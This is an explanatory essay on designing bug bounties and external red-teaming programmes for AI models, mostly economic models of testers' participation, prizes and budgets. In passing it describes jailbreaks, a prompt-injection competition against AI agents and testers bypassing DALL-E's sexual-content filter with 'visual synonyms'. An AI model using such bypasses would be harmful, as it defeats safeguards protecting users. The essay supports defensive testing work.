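# Recruiting more testers or paying more for findings: designing bug bounties and external red-teaming for AI models

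## How AI bug bounties and external red-teaming work, and what a budget can buy

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and AI companies now use them to find ways to make a model misbehave, for instance by giving out instructions for a weapon or leaking a user's data. External red-teaming is a wider term for testing in which people outside the developer try to make a model fail, whether they work for a fee, for a prize or unpaid. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

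Bounties are based on the premise that a crowd finds bugs efficiently. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of bounty programmes, links this to diversity, because nobody knows beforehand where the bugs are and it helps to have different kinds of searchers. A designer with a limited budget can spend it on getting more people to look or on paying more to those who find something.

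Bug bounties came to AI from computer security. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that people outside a developer had too little incentive, and no formal process, to report bias and safety problems. They recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties" but did not settle how to price findings.

### From scope to repair

A programme begins with its scope, the written statement of which systems outsiders may test and which failures count. Many AI companies have none. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Eleven vendors mentioned jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, but only three accepted them as valid findings,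 so a tester who finds a real weakness may earn nothing for it.

Some programmes are open to anyone, while others take people by application or invitation. The organiser then decides what testers can access. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of access, from an early model without safeguards to the released product. Testing an early model shows the developer its underlying capabilities, but later training may make the results obsolete. Testing the released product covers the safeguards that users have, but users are already exposed to any flaws it reveals. Testers who can connect a script to the model can try far more inputs than those who type into a chat window.

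A tester who finds a problem files a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems and found forms with between seven and 53 fields. Longer forms bring in fewer reports but make each one quicker to process. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the location and how the tester reached the model (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product). Of these details, most of the forms include only the model's name.

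The next step is triage, which means checking, ranking and de-duplicating the reports. It can be the largest job in the programme. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives the counts for a public competition in which participants hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read. After the organisers removed duplicates, 464 participants had made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants submitted about 146 attempts each on average, and roughly seven in eight submissions failed.

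The organiser pays for the reports that pass triage, and the developer tries to fix the flaws they describe. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, for example, found that "visual synonyms" bypassed its defences against sexual content, and the company strengthened those defences before release. Ahmad and colleagues also describe how OpenAI turns testers' prompts into automated tests, which it can rerun cheaply on later models.

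### Four forms of programme

Programmes differ mainly in who may enter and what the organiser pays for. The payment rule also determines how the total cost changes as more testers join.

| Form | Who may enter | What the organiser pays | Payouts as the crowd grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | A reward for each valid flaw | Rise with each new flaw found |
| Invited bounty | People the organiser selects | A reward for each valid flaw, or one prize for the first | Rise, up to the total on offer |
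| Contracted red team | Hired experts or firms | A fee for their time, whatever they find | Rise with each person hired |
| Prize competition | Usually anyone who registers | Shares of a fixed pool | Stay fixed, so the average share shrinks |

Of the vendors Piao and colleagues studied, 40% ran a paid bounty and about 16% accepted reports without paying. Ten ran private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see.

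Real programmes often mix the forms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) admitted testers by application, as an invited bounty does, but offered its full prize only to the first person with a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across many different requests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online round that was open to any adult resident of the United States and enrolled 457 people. The organisers used this round to vet testers for a later in-person exercise, drawing its red team from the 30 highest scorers.

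### The two choices and the budget

Recruitment, as a spending choice, covers everything that enlarges the invited crowd (written n), which is everyone allowed to search, whether or not they do. It includes outreach, vetting, onboarding, free access to the model and broader eligibility rules. Those who do search are called active searchers.

Payouts vary in level, spread and certainty. The level is the prize (V), the reward promised for a finding. The spread is how the organiser divides the money. For example, the competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) split a pool of $171,800 among rewards for total successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Certainty is how well a tester can predict what a given finding will earn. It is low when the company alone decides what to pay, as OpenAI does in its safety bounty, according to SecurityWeek.

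The whole budget can then be written as one identity:

**Budget = (recruitment cost per person × people invited) + expected payouts + triage**

Recruitment costs grow in proportion to the number of testers. Triage costs grow with the number of reports, including worthless ones, so they usually rise with the number of testers too. But if there is one prize for one flaw, the expected payout is the prize multiplied by the probability of discovery (the chance that at least one tester finds the flaw), so it can never exceed the prize, however many testers join.

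Suppose, for illustration, that recruitment costs $200 a person and the organiser invites 100 people, offering $20,000 for a flaw that they have a 50% chance of finding. They file 120 reports, each costing $50 to review. The budget is $20,000 for recruitment, $10,000 in expected payouts and $6,000 for triage, or $36,000 in all. If the organiser invites 200 people instead, and the same share of them search, equally well and independently of one another, the probability of discovery rises to 75% and the budget to $67,000. Doubling the prize instead would bring the budget to only $46,000, but the extra $10,000 improves the chance of discovery only if the larger prize draws in people who would otherwise have stayed out or makes those already searching look harder. The better choice therefore depends on how people respond, which the budget identity can't predict.

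The two choices also overlap. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in a 2023 report on AI safety bounties that traditional bug bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money, so prize money also helps recruit testers. Free access is likewise a recruitment expense that also lowers the search cost (c), which is everything a tester gives up to search, minus any enjoyment or reputation gained.

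The recruitment term is harder to estimate for an open bounty. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models a private programme as a fixed number of invited people and a public one as a crowd that grows without limit. No organiser pays to recruit an unlimited crowd, so the practical figure for a public programme is the number of people its outreach reaches. There are also set-up costs. Rethink Priorities put a trial programme at $50,000 to $500,000, plus one to six months of a manager's time. These costs affect the choice between recruiting more testers and paying more for findings only where they differ between the two.

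### What the designer may want to maximise

Suppose first that the designer fears one grave flaw and wants the best chance of finding it. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) presents an economic model of such searches, in which the organiser gains W if someone finds the flaw and pays out V, and so tries to maximise (W − V) multiplied by the probability of discovery. If k people search and each has a probability q of finding the flaw (the find rate), the probability of discovery is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At a find rate of 2%, fifty active searchers give a 64% chance of discovery, a hundred give 87% and a hundred and fifty give 95%. Each further fifty adds less, because a second finder of the same flaw is worth nothing to the designer.

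Extra testers are more useful to a designer who wants to find as many distinct flaws as possible. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* gives every bug its own value, difficulty and prize, so a tester who is redundant on one bug may be the only person to find another. Kennedy and colleagues had a related aim, which red-teamers call coverage. They wanted to see the whole range of harms a system can do, so they recruited from many professions. For coverage, thirty testers with different backgrounds may be more useful than a hundred with the same one.

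Gersbach and colleagues point out that ordinary crowdsourcing contests have a different goal, which is to get the best single entry. When that is the goal, the number of adequate reports hardly matters. The designer needs a few exceptional testers to take part, and attracting one more of them may be worth a great deal.

The hardest thing to buy is evidence that no serious flaw remains. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) argue in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* that testing can never rule out unwanted behaviour, because the range of possible inputs is too large. They propose measuring how much money or skill it takes to produce the behaviour. On this view, a programme that finds nothing can still be informative, but only if people searched. If each searcher has a 2% chance of finding an existing flaw, a hundred active searchers would miss it 13% of the time.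 If only thirty of the hundred searched, they would miss it 55% of the time, and the organiser of an open bounty may not know how many did. A contracted red team that logs its hours gives clearer evidence of how much searching took place, though from fewer people.

### How AI findings differ from software bugs

Much of the experience with bounties comes from software, and people disagree about how far AI flaws differ from software flaws. Piao and colleagues set out the case for treating them alike, arguing that if a command leaks private data, it hardly matters whether it exploited a database or a language model. Vendors seem to agree when the harm is a familiar one. When their policies mentioned AI flaws defined by a security breach, such as access to another customer's data, they accepted them 91% of the time. The analogy with software is much weaker for failures in what a model writes.

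One reason is that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed now and fail a minute later. Five vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI findings. A reviewer has to run an attack several times and then decide how often it must succeed to earn payment.

Near-duplicates are another difficulty. Two reports of the same software bug usually lead back to the same piece of code, but a tester can reword an attack on a model endlessly. The organisers of the prompt-injection competition removed duplicates by hashing, which matches only identical text, so reworded copies would have stayed in the count. OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest. It drew 1,500 entries, which one researcher told Rethink Priorities added examples of known problems but revealed no new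 kind of failure. Duplicates still have some value, because developers can use the frequency of each attack to see which are easiest to carry out. A single attack may also work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the tester has to notify each company separately.

Severity is also more a matter of judgement than it usually is in software. Rehse and colleagues give the example of invented facts, which are harmless in a short story but harmful in political news. They propose that independent validators rate each finding and that rewards rise with harm and novelty. In some earlier red-teaming, testers rated their own success. Companies also price AI flaws differently. Of the 33 bounties that Piao and colleagues found with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary bugs,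 nine generally paid more and four paid less.

The analogy with software bug bounties seems weakest when it comes to repair. A patch can permanently fix a software flaw, but blocking one jailbreak seldom blocks the whole class, so the next tester may collect a reward for a close variant. A Google policy quoted by Piao and colleagues excludes jailbreaks partly because full mitigation "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI will consider flaws outside the listed categories of its safety bounty case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have discrete remedies. Brundage and colleagues argued that a bounty may be worth paying even when no fix exists, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits.

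Some findings are also too dangerous to publish because the flaw cannot be fixed. In software security, researchers commonly give the vendor a period to respond and then disclose the flaw. If the developer cannot fix a jailbreak that yields instructions for a pathogen, waiting does not make disclosure safe, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known technique can speed up its misuse. Some evidence, such as child sexual abuse material, is illegal even to hold. Longpre and colleagues do not accept such material through their own form and direct anyone reporting it to the appropriate authorities. Secrecy means that the designer has fewer eligible testers, must vet each one more thoroughly and can offer them less public credit alongside the money. Rethink Priorities also worried that private programmes would suppress vivid examples of AI failure that testers would otherwise have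 posted online, where policymakers might have noticed them.

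## Search models: when a larger crowd helps and when a larger prize does

A designer choosing between recruiting more testers and paying more has to predict how testers will respond to more rivals or a larger prize. The Crowdsearch model of Gersbach and colleagues predicts this for a simple case, in which a crowd competes for one prize by looking for one flaw. The model began as a study of bug bounties for blockchains, where flaws are hard to repair after release. Arbitrum's *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, a forum post that summarises the earlier version, lists three design choices: how many people to invite, whether to add paid experts, and whether to plant known flaws.

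### Who decides to search

The designer invites n people to search for a flaw and offers a prize V for finding it. Each person knows their own search cost but knows only the distribution of other people's costs, F, where F(c) is the share of people whose cost is c or less. Anyone who searches incurs their cost and finds the flaw with probability q, independently of everyone else. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, gets the whole prize.

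A person searches if their expected winnings exceed their cost. Expected winnings are the same for everyone but costs differ, so people search only if their cost is below a single threshold, c∗. Each of the n invitees therefore searches with probability F(c∗), and the expected number of searchers is nF(c∗).

The chance that a given invitee both searches and finds the flaw is qF(c∗). All n of them miss it with probability (1 − qF(c∗))^n, so the probability of discovery is:

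**P = 1 − (1 − qF(c∗))^n**

If anyone finds the flaw, exactly one searcher gets the prize, and every searcher has the same odds. A searcher's chance of winning is therefore the probability of discovery divided by the expected number of searchers. Someone whose cost is exactly at the threshold must break even, which gives the condition that determines the threshold:

**c∗ = V × [1 − (1 − qF(c∗))^n] / (nF(c∗))**

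The threshold is on both sides of the equation because each tester's decision depends on how many others search. With ten invitees, a prize of 1, a find rate of 1/2 and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.279. Each invitee then has about a 28% chance of searching, so on average 2.79 people search, and they find the flaw 77.7% of the time. Each searcher's chance of winning the prize is 0.777 divided by 2.79, or 0.279, so a tester with a cost of 0.279 breaks even.

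The equation has only one solution under the paper's assumptions, but some cost distributions violate them. Gersbach and colleagues give a two-person example, with many costs bunched in the middle, in which one tester can be more willing to search because the other is less willing, and a range of such pairings is stable. So in a small programme, a designer who knew the distribution of costs might still be unable to predict who will search.

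### Why more rivals can lower the chance of discovery

A larger prize raises the threshold, so more of the same n people search and the probability of discovery rises, until everyone is searching. Inviting more people adds people who might find the flaw, but it also reduces each person's chance of winning, which lowers the threshold. This second effect, called crowding out, can outweigh the first.

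One of the paper's examples uses the distribution F(c) = c^20 for costs between 0 and 1, so almost everyone has a cost close to 1. The prize is 1, and anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw.

| People invited | Threshold | Chance that each one searches | Probability of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.915 | 17% | 0.3106 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 11% | 0.2924 |
| 4 | 0.883 | 8% | 0.2917 |
| 5 | 0.874 | 7% | 0.2948 |
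| 6 | 0.867 | 6% | 0.2989 |

Going from two invitees to four lowers the threshold by less than 4%, but so many people have costs close to it that each invitee's chance of searching halves. The expected number of searchers hardly changes, and the probability of discovery falls from 31.1% to 29.2%. Solving the equation for larger crowds shows that this probability then rises slowly, and that the designer needs nine invitees to do better than with two.

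In the paper's other example, costs are spread evenly and the prize is nearly twice the highest cost. Almost everyone already searches when there are two invitees, so adding people mostly deters those who would have taken part. The chance of discovery falls from 99.99% with two invitees to 99.23% with four. The loss is small in both examples, but a designer who paid to recruit the extra people would have made discovery less likely.

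In both examples, anyone who searches finds the flaw. When a flaw is hard to find, rivals seldom find it either, so an extra rival barely reduces anyone's expected winnings. Gersbach and colleagues prove that for cost distributions of the form c^α, there is a find rate below which inviting more people always helps, whatever the prize. Solving their condition gives a threshold of about 72% for evenly spread costs and about 9% for c^20. A flaw that one searcher in fifty would find has a find rate of 2%, well below both thresholds. They also show that, for a broad class of distributions, the probability of discovery eventually rises with the size of the crowd, even if it falls at first.

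The reversal is therefore mainly a concern for small programmes looking for easy flaws. In large programmes, crowding out matters because it limits how much the crowd can ever find.

### What an unlimited crowd can find

As the crowd grows, the threshold falls towards the lowest search cost anyone has. The result depends on whether that cost is zero. Gersbach and colleagues compare two cases with a prize of 1 and a find rate of 1/2. Costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first case and from 1/4 to 5/4 in the second.

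| People invited | Costs 0 to 1: expected searchers | Costs 0 to 1: probability of discovery | Costs 1/4 to 5/4: expected searchers | Costs 1/4 to 5/4: probability of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.777 | 1.3 | 0.484 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.994 | 2.7 | 0.740 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.9999 | 3.1 | 0.790 |
| No limit | No limit | 1 | 3.2 | 0.797 |

If the lowest search cost is zero, some people will search even for a tiny chance of winning. The expected number of searchers keeps growing with the crowd, roughly as its square root when costs are evenly spread, and the chance of discovery approaches 100%. If some people enjoy searching for its own sake, their costs are negative and they search whatever the odds, so the number of searchers grows in proportion to the crowd.

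If even the cheapest tester has a positive cost, expected winnings can't fall below that cost, because nobody would search. The expected number of searchers then levels off at a value κ. Writing c₀ for the lowest cost, κ solves:

**c₀ = V × (1 − e^(−qκ)) / κ**

The probability of discovery levels off at 1 − e^(−qκ) as more people are invited. In the second case, κ is 3.19 and the limit is 79.7%, so an organiser who had already invited 1,000 people would gain less than one percentage point, however many more they invited.

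This ceiling depends only on the ratio of qV, the amount a lone searcher would expect to win, to the lowest cost, and not on the shape of the cost distribution. Solving the equation gives a ceiling of 37% when qV is 1.25 times the lowest cost, 80% at twice the lowest cost, 94% at three times and 98% at four times. A large crowd can therefore be nearly certain to find the flaw even if nobody searches for free, as long as the prize is large enough to make qV several times the lowest cost.

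The designer can improve the ratio by doubling the prize or by halving the lowest search cost, for instance through free access or better testing tools. Both raise the ceiling by the same amount. Halving the search cost leads to half the expected payout of doubling the prize, but the designer has to pay for the tools.

### A worked budget

Suppose the second case describes a real programme with a $25,000 prize. Search costs then range from $6,250 to $31,250, which might represent weeks of skilled work. The table applies the model's equation to five plans.

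| Plan | Probability of discovery | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 invited, $25,000 prize | 48% | $12,100 |
| 100 invited, $25,000 prize | 74% | $18,500 |
| 1,000 invited, $25,000 prize | 79% | $19,800 |
| 10 invited, $50,000 prize | 79% | $39,700 |
| 100 invited, $27,600 prize | 79% | $21,800 |

Doubling the prize with ten invitees gives a probability of 0.795, slightly better than the 0.790 from inviting 1,000 people at the old prize. The expected payout is about $20,000 higher, but there are 990 fewer people to recruit. Doubling the prize is therefore cheaper if each extra invitee costs more than about $20 to recruit. At $200 a person, recruiting the extra 990 would cost $198,000.

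That $20 is an average, and the first few recruits are worth far more than the last. With only ten invitees, the designer would need a prize of about $42,700 to reach 74%, and would expect to pay out $31,600. Inviting another 90 people would reach the same 74% with about $13,000 less in expected payouts, so each of them is worth up to $145. The next 900 are worth only about $2 each, because with a hundred people already invited, raising the prize by a tenth does as much as inviting them. With these costs, a sensible designer would probably recruit several dozen people and spend the rest of the budget on the prize.

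If the prize and every tester's cost were ten times smaller, these break-even figures would be too, because only the ratio of costs to the prize affects the probabilities. The $20 figure, for example, would become $2.

The advice reverses if costs run from zero to $25,000. Ten invitees find the flaw 78% of the time at the original prize. Doubling the prize raises this to 91%, with an expected payout of $45,500. Inviting 23 people at the original prize also reaches 91%, but with an expected payout of $22,800. Recruiting is therefore cheaper unless each of the 13 extra people costs more than about $1,750. With a hundred invitees at the original prize, the probability rises to 99.4% and the expected payout to $24,800.

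Lowering every tester's cost by $6,250 therefore raises the break-even recruitment cost from about $20 a person to about $1,750. A designer who plans to invite a large crowd needs to know the lowest costs among testers, and the average is a poor guide to them. Surveys of testers' motives can help establish whether some people have almost no cost.

### The best prize

The comparison so far takes the target probability as given. If finding the flaw is worth W to the designer, the aim is to maximise (W − V) × P. Gersbach and colleagues simplify this problem by rearranging the threshold condition, which shows that the expected payout equals the threshold multiplied by the expected number of searchers:

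**V × P = c∗ × nF(c∗)**

On average, the designer pays every searcher as much as the most reluctant one requires, including those who would have searched for less. The designer can therefore choose the best threshold first and then work out which prize produces it. Writing f for the density of costs, the best threshold c solves:

**Wq × (1 − qF(c))^(n−1) = c + F(c)/f(c)**

The left side is the gain from adding one more searcher, which is W times the chance that this person finds the flaw and nobody else does. The right side is that person's cost plus the extra money paid to people who would have searched anyway. If W is below the lowest cost divided by q, no prize is worth offering. If W is very high, the best prize is just large enough to get everyone to search.

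A larger crowd can push the best prize either way. It reduces the value of an additional searcher, but it also reduces each tester's chance of winning, so the designer has to offer more to get the same threshold. In the limit of a very large crowd the best prize has a formula:

**V = W × c₀ × [ln(Wq) − ln(c₀)] / (Wq − c₀)**

At that prize, the probability of discovery is 1 − c₀/(Wq). In the dollar example with a lowest cost of $6,250, a designer who values the discovery at $250,000 should offer about $39,400, which gives a 95% chance of success. If the discovery is worth four times as much, $1 million, the best prize is only 1.4 times as large, about $55,500, because the chance of failure was already just 5%. If the lowest cost is zero, the best prize shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

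The same calculation puts a limit on what recruitment is worth. With only ten invitees and a discovery worth $250,000, the best prize is about $59,500, which gives an 85% chance of success. The designer then expects to gain $161,000 after payouts, compared with $200,000 from an unlimited crowd, so recruiting everyone beyond the first ten is worth at most about $39,000.

### Unequal skill and hired experts

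In an extension of the model, testers differ in skill, and everyone knows each tester's find rate. Better testers have higher participation thresholds: they are willing to search at a higher cost because they are more likely to find the flaw. The designer also wants them to search more often, since they respond more readily to a given prize and contribute more to the result.

The model doesn't support a general rule of inviting only the best testers. Gersbach and colleagues return to their small-crowd examples and make the testers' skills differ very slightly. A skill requirement that admits only the top two helps in the example where two invitees do better than four, but excluding the weakest person hurts in the one where six do better than five. They point out that even a programme restricted to weaker testers could do better than one open to all. These examples rely on tiny differences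 in skill, though, and a designer with records of past performance would usually choose between people whose skills differ much more.

Hiring an expert combines a bounty with contracted work. In the model, the expert always searches, finds the flaw with probability qₑ and has the same claim on the prize as anyone else. The crowd knows this and searches less, so whether the total probability of discovery rises depends on how good the expert is. Hiring an expert with a find rate of qF(c∗), where c∗ is the threshold that would apply with one more ordinary invitee, has exactly the same effect on that probability as adding the invitee. In the c^20 example with two invitees, such an expert finds the flaw about 11% of the time, and hiring them lowers the probability of discovery from 31.1% to 29.2%. However, according to the summary on Arbitrum's forum, paid experts can make a bounty more efficient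 even though they shrink the crowd.

In the dollar example, with ten invitees and a $25,000 prize, adding an expert with the same find rate as the crowd, 1/2, raises the probability of discovery from 48% to 66%, although the crowd's own chance of finding the flaw falls to 31%. Raising the prize to about $35,000 would also give 66%, but the expected payout would be $23,000 instead of $16,400, so hiring the expert is cheaper if the fee is below about $6,600. The expert can also expect to win about $10,400 in prize money, so a fee near that limit could attract someone whose search costs as much as $17,000.

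The result depends on whether the organiser keeps the prize money when the expert finds the flaw. If so, a lone tester in this example expects to win only $6,250, which equals the lowest cost any tester has, so nobody in the crowd searches. A contracted red team run alongside a bounty is therefore likely to deter outsiders, especially if its findings remove flaws from the bounty.

### One prize or several

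Gersbach and colleagues show that, when the total prize money is fixed in the model, a single prize gives the highest participation and the highest probability of discovery, and n equal prizes give the lowest. A tester who finds the flaw has a chance at the first prize, but a second prize is paid only if somebody else finds it too. Money assigned to second place often goes unclaimed, so testers give it less weight.

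A designer who also cares about the payout may still prefer to split a fixed pot. In the paper's example, finding the flaw is worth 2, the pot is 1, the two invitees have search costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every search finds the flaw. A single prize gives an 89% chance of discovery and a net gain of 0.889. Splitting the pot into prizes of 3/4 and 1/4 lowers the chance to 84% but raises the net gain to 0.96, because the designer pays out less on average.

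The split helps here only because the pot was too large. A single prize of about 0.86 would give the same 84% chance of discovery and the same expected payout. Splitting has no advantage in this model if the designer can also choose the size of the prize.

### Planting a flaw

Testers may also hesitate because they don't know whether there is anything to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* proposes that the organiser plant a flaw and pay for its discovery. The planted flaw has no value in itself, but looking for real flaws at the same time takes no extra effort, so someone drawn by the easy reward may also find a real one.

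The model in that paper limits the total prize money the organiser can promise. A dollar promised for a planted flaw that every searcher will find is a much stronger incentive than a dollar promised for a real flaw that may not exist and is hard to find. One planted flaw is enough, because the easiest flaw to find gives the most incentive per dollar promised. Planting is useful when the organiser values finding real flaws highly, when such flaws probably exist, or when the prize budget is small.

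The paper's worked example has two testers, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The real flaw exists with probability 1/2, a searcher has a 1/2 chance of finding it if it exists, and the discovery is worth 2. With a prize budget of 0.5 and no planted flaw, the best threshold the organiser can reach is 0.121. With a planted flaw, the organiser can reach the ideal threshold of 0.222, for instance by offering about 0.34 for the real flaw and 0.16 for the planted one. The paper prints a split of 4/14 and 3/14, but its own equation gives a threshold of 0.254 for that split. Planting a flaw raises the chance of finding the real flaw, if it exists, from 12% to 21%, and raises the organiser's expected net gain from 0.088 to 0.111.

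Planting a flaw reduces the money an organiser has to promise, but not the expected payout. An organiser who could promise 0.94 for the real flaw would reach the ideal threshold without planting anything, and would pay the same amount on average. The method therefore suits an organiser who can't credibly promise a large prize. Even then, the earlier version of Crowdsearch found that it can be best to plant a flaw only with some probability, once the organiser counts the cost of the extra rewards.

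Testers also have to believe that the planted flaw exists. The organiser could publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand (a sealed record it can open later but can't alter) or ask a notary to confirm the flaw. A zero-knowledge proof would show testers from the start that the flaw exists without revealing where it is, but such proofs are still hard to produce for practical software.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* suggests other uses for a planted flaw that may matter more to an AI developer than the saving in promised prizes. An organiser who knows how hard the flaw is to find can use the number of people who report it to estimate how many searched and how far they got, which may be otherwise unknown in an open bounty. Reports from people who also found the planted flaw could be triaged first. In a language model, the flaw might be a secret that testers can extract, although the developer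 would have to make sure that planting it did not weaken the model for real users.

### How well the assumptions fit AI models

The largest mismatch is that AI models have many flaws. Both papers allow for this by adding up the expected reward from each flaw in the threshold condition, while the tester still pays one search cost. The budget example changes considerably if the flaws are also hard to find. Suppose there are ten flaws, each with a 5% find rate and its own $25,000 prize. A lone searcher still expects to win $12,500, and search costs still range from $6,250 to $31,250.

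Ten invitees now find about 1.1 flaws on average. Doubling every prize raises this to 2.7, with an expected payout of $135,000. At the old prizes, a hundred invitees would find 4.6 flaws, with an expected payout of $116,000. Recruiting therefore finds more flaws for less money, even if it costs $200 a person, so the advice from the one-flaw example no longer holds. This result is due more to the low find rate than to the number of flaws, because ten people are too few to find something this hard and extra rivals barely discourage anyone. A single flaw with a 5% find rate and a $250,000 prize would give the same probabilities. Even an unlimited crowd would still find only about eight of the ten flaws at these prizes.

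If the organiser counts all rewordings of a jailbreak as one flaw with one prize, testers compete as they do in the model. If it pays for each rewording, testers do little to reduce each other's winnings, but the organiser's total payout is no longer capped.

Another simplification is that testers either search fully or not at all. Gersbach and colleagues defend this by noting that searches often have large fixed entry costs and that people tend to commit once they start. That seems reasonable for a bounty that requires vetting and weeks of preparation, but less so when anyone can type a few prompts into a chat window, stop and come back later. A larger prize may then make existing testers work longer without attracting new ones. Models with variable effort can capture this possibility.

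Assuming that testers find flaws independently probably overstates the value of adding more testers. Three independent testers, each with a find rate of 1/2, have an 87.5% chance of finding the flaw. If all three try the same published jailbreak and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is 50%, and adding similar testers would not raise it. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* allows testers to have different find rates for different flaws, which can represent specialised skills, but it still treats each find as independent. The more techniques testers share, the less the number invited indicates how thorough the search will be.

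## Auction and contest models: how the number of rivals changes effort

Testers may stop searching sooner when they face a rival, even if the rival doesn't deter them from starting. The Crowdsearch model leaves out this response. Economists study it with contest models, in which people choose how much effort to put in and each person's chance of winning depends on the others' effort.

The usual starting point is the all-pay auction, a contest in which everyone spends effort but only the winner is paid. *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) uses it to model websites where people pick one of many contests and compete for its reward. A bounty with a single prize is similar. If ten people each spend a week attacking an AI model, nine may earn nothing.

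Auctions and contests are imperfect models of bug bounties. The highest effort always wins an all-pay auction, but luck matters in a search, so someone who works for a month can lose to someone who stumbles on the flaw in an afternoon. The organiser of a design contest can often use the losing entries, whereas a second report of the same flaw is only a duplicate. An auction also always has a winner, while a bounty goes unpaid if nobody finds a flaw.

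### Equal testers and no luck

Suppose that n testers have equal costs and all know it. Measure each tester's effort by what it costs them, and give the prize V to whoever makes the most effort. They can't all settle on a predictable amount, because anyone could then win for certain by spending a dollar more. In equilibrium each tester picks an amount at random. If G(x) is the chance that a tester spends x or less, someone who spends x beats all the others with probability G(x)^(n−1). Competition drives expected profit to zero, so for every amount x between 0 and V:

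**V × G(x)^(n−1) = x**

Each tester's effort therefore has the same distribution as V × u^(n−1), where u is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of u^(n−1) is 1/n, so each tester's expected effort is V/n, and the total is V for any n of two or more. The tester with the highest u makes the highest effort, which gives:

**Expected highest effort = Vn / (2n − 1)**

With two testers competing for a prize V, the highest effort is 0.67V on average, and it falls towards 0.5V as more join. At least two testers are needed, because one alone could win with very little effort, but adding more does not raise the average total effort. It also makes it more likely that nobody tries hard. The chance that even the highest effort is below a tenth of the prize is 1% with two testers and nearly 8% with ten.

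Moldovanu and Sela (2000) point out in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* that this equilibrium is only one of many when there are three or more testers. Some testers may stay out completely, but the rest still spend V in total on average.

### When luck decides the winner

In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, as with raffle tickets. This fits a search in which someone who tries twice as many attacks is twice as likely to find the flaw first. A tester who spends e, while the others spend R in total, expects to gain V × e/(e + R) − e. Another dollar of effort is worthwhile until V × R/(e + R)² falls to 1. If all n testers are equal, R is (n − 1) × e, and so:

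**Each tester's effort = V(n − 1)/n², and total effort = V(n − 1)/n**

The table compares the two models for a prize of $20,000.

| Testers | All-pay: each tester's expected effort | All-pay: expected highest effort | All-pay: total | Tullock: each tester's effort | Tullock: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | $13,333 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $11,429 | $20,000 | $3,750 | $15,000 |
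| 10 | $2,000 | $10,526 | $20,000 | $1,800 | $18,000 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $10,256 | $20,000 | $950 | $19,000 |

In the Tullock contest, two testers together make only half as much effort as in the all-pay auction, because trying slightly harder than a rival barely improves a tester's odds of winning. Unlike in the auction, recruiting more testers raises total effort toward the prize value, V, but never above it.

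Doubling the prize doubles every dollar figure in the table. In the all-pay model, raising the prize is the only way to increase total effort. In the Tullock model, recruiting more testers also increases it, so the designer can compare the two options. Going from two testers to four raises total effort to $15,000. Getting that much effort from two testers would require raising the prize by $10,000, to $30,000, so each of the two recruits is worth up to $5,000. Going from ten testers to twenty has the same effect as raising the prize by about $1,100, so each recruit is worth only about $110.

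These figures assume that the recruits are as good as the existing testers. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the equilibrium for unequal contestants, in which some make no effort. Applied here, its formula means that when two equal testers compete, a third will stay out if the same searching costs them more than twice as much. When ten compete, an eleventh will stay out if it costs them 11% more. Recruiting less skilled people may therefore add testers without adding any searching.

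### When nobody may find the flaw

Both models assume that somebody always wins. To drop that assumption, suppose that finding the flaw takes s dollars of work on average, with luck deciding how much it takes in practice. If total effort is X, the probability of discovery is 1 − e^(−X/s). A tester who spends x has a share x/X of that probability, so their expected winnings are:

**V × (x/X) × (1 − e^(−X/s))**

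Solving for the effort at which equal testers stop gives the following probabilities of discovery for an easier flaw and a harder one.

| Testers and prize | Flaw that takes $6,250 of work | Flaw that takes $20,000 of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 testers, $25,000 | 90% | 26% |
| 10 testers, $25,000 | 97% | 34% |
| Unlimited testers, $25,000 | 98% | 37% |
| 2 testers, $50,000 | 98% | 75% |
| 10 testers, $50,000 | 99.9% | 87% |

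In this model, adding a rival never lowers the probability of discovery, as it does in some of the Crowdsearch examples. Each tester reduces their effort slightly when a rival joins, but the newcomer more than makes up for the reduction. Recruitment still has the same limit as in Crowdsearch.

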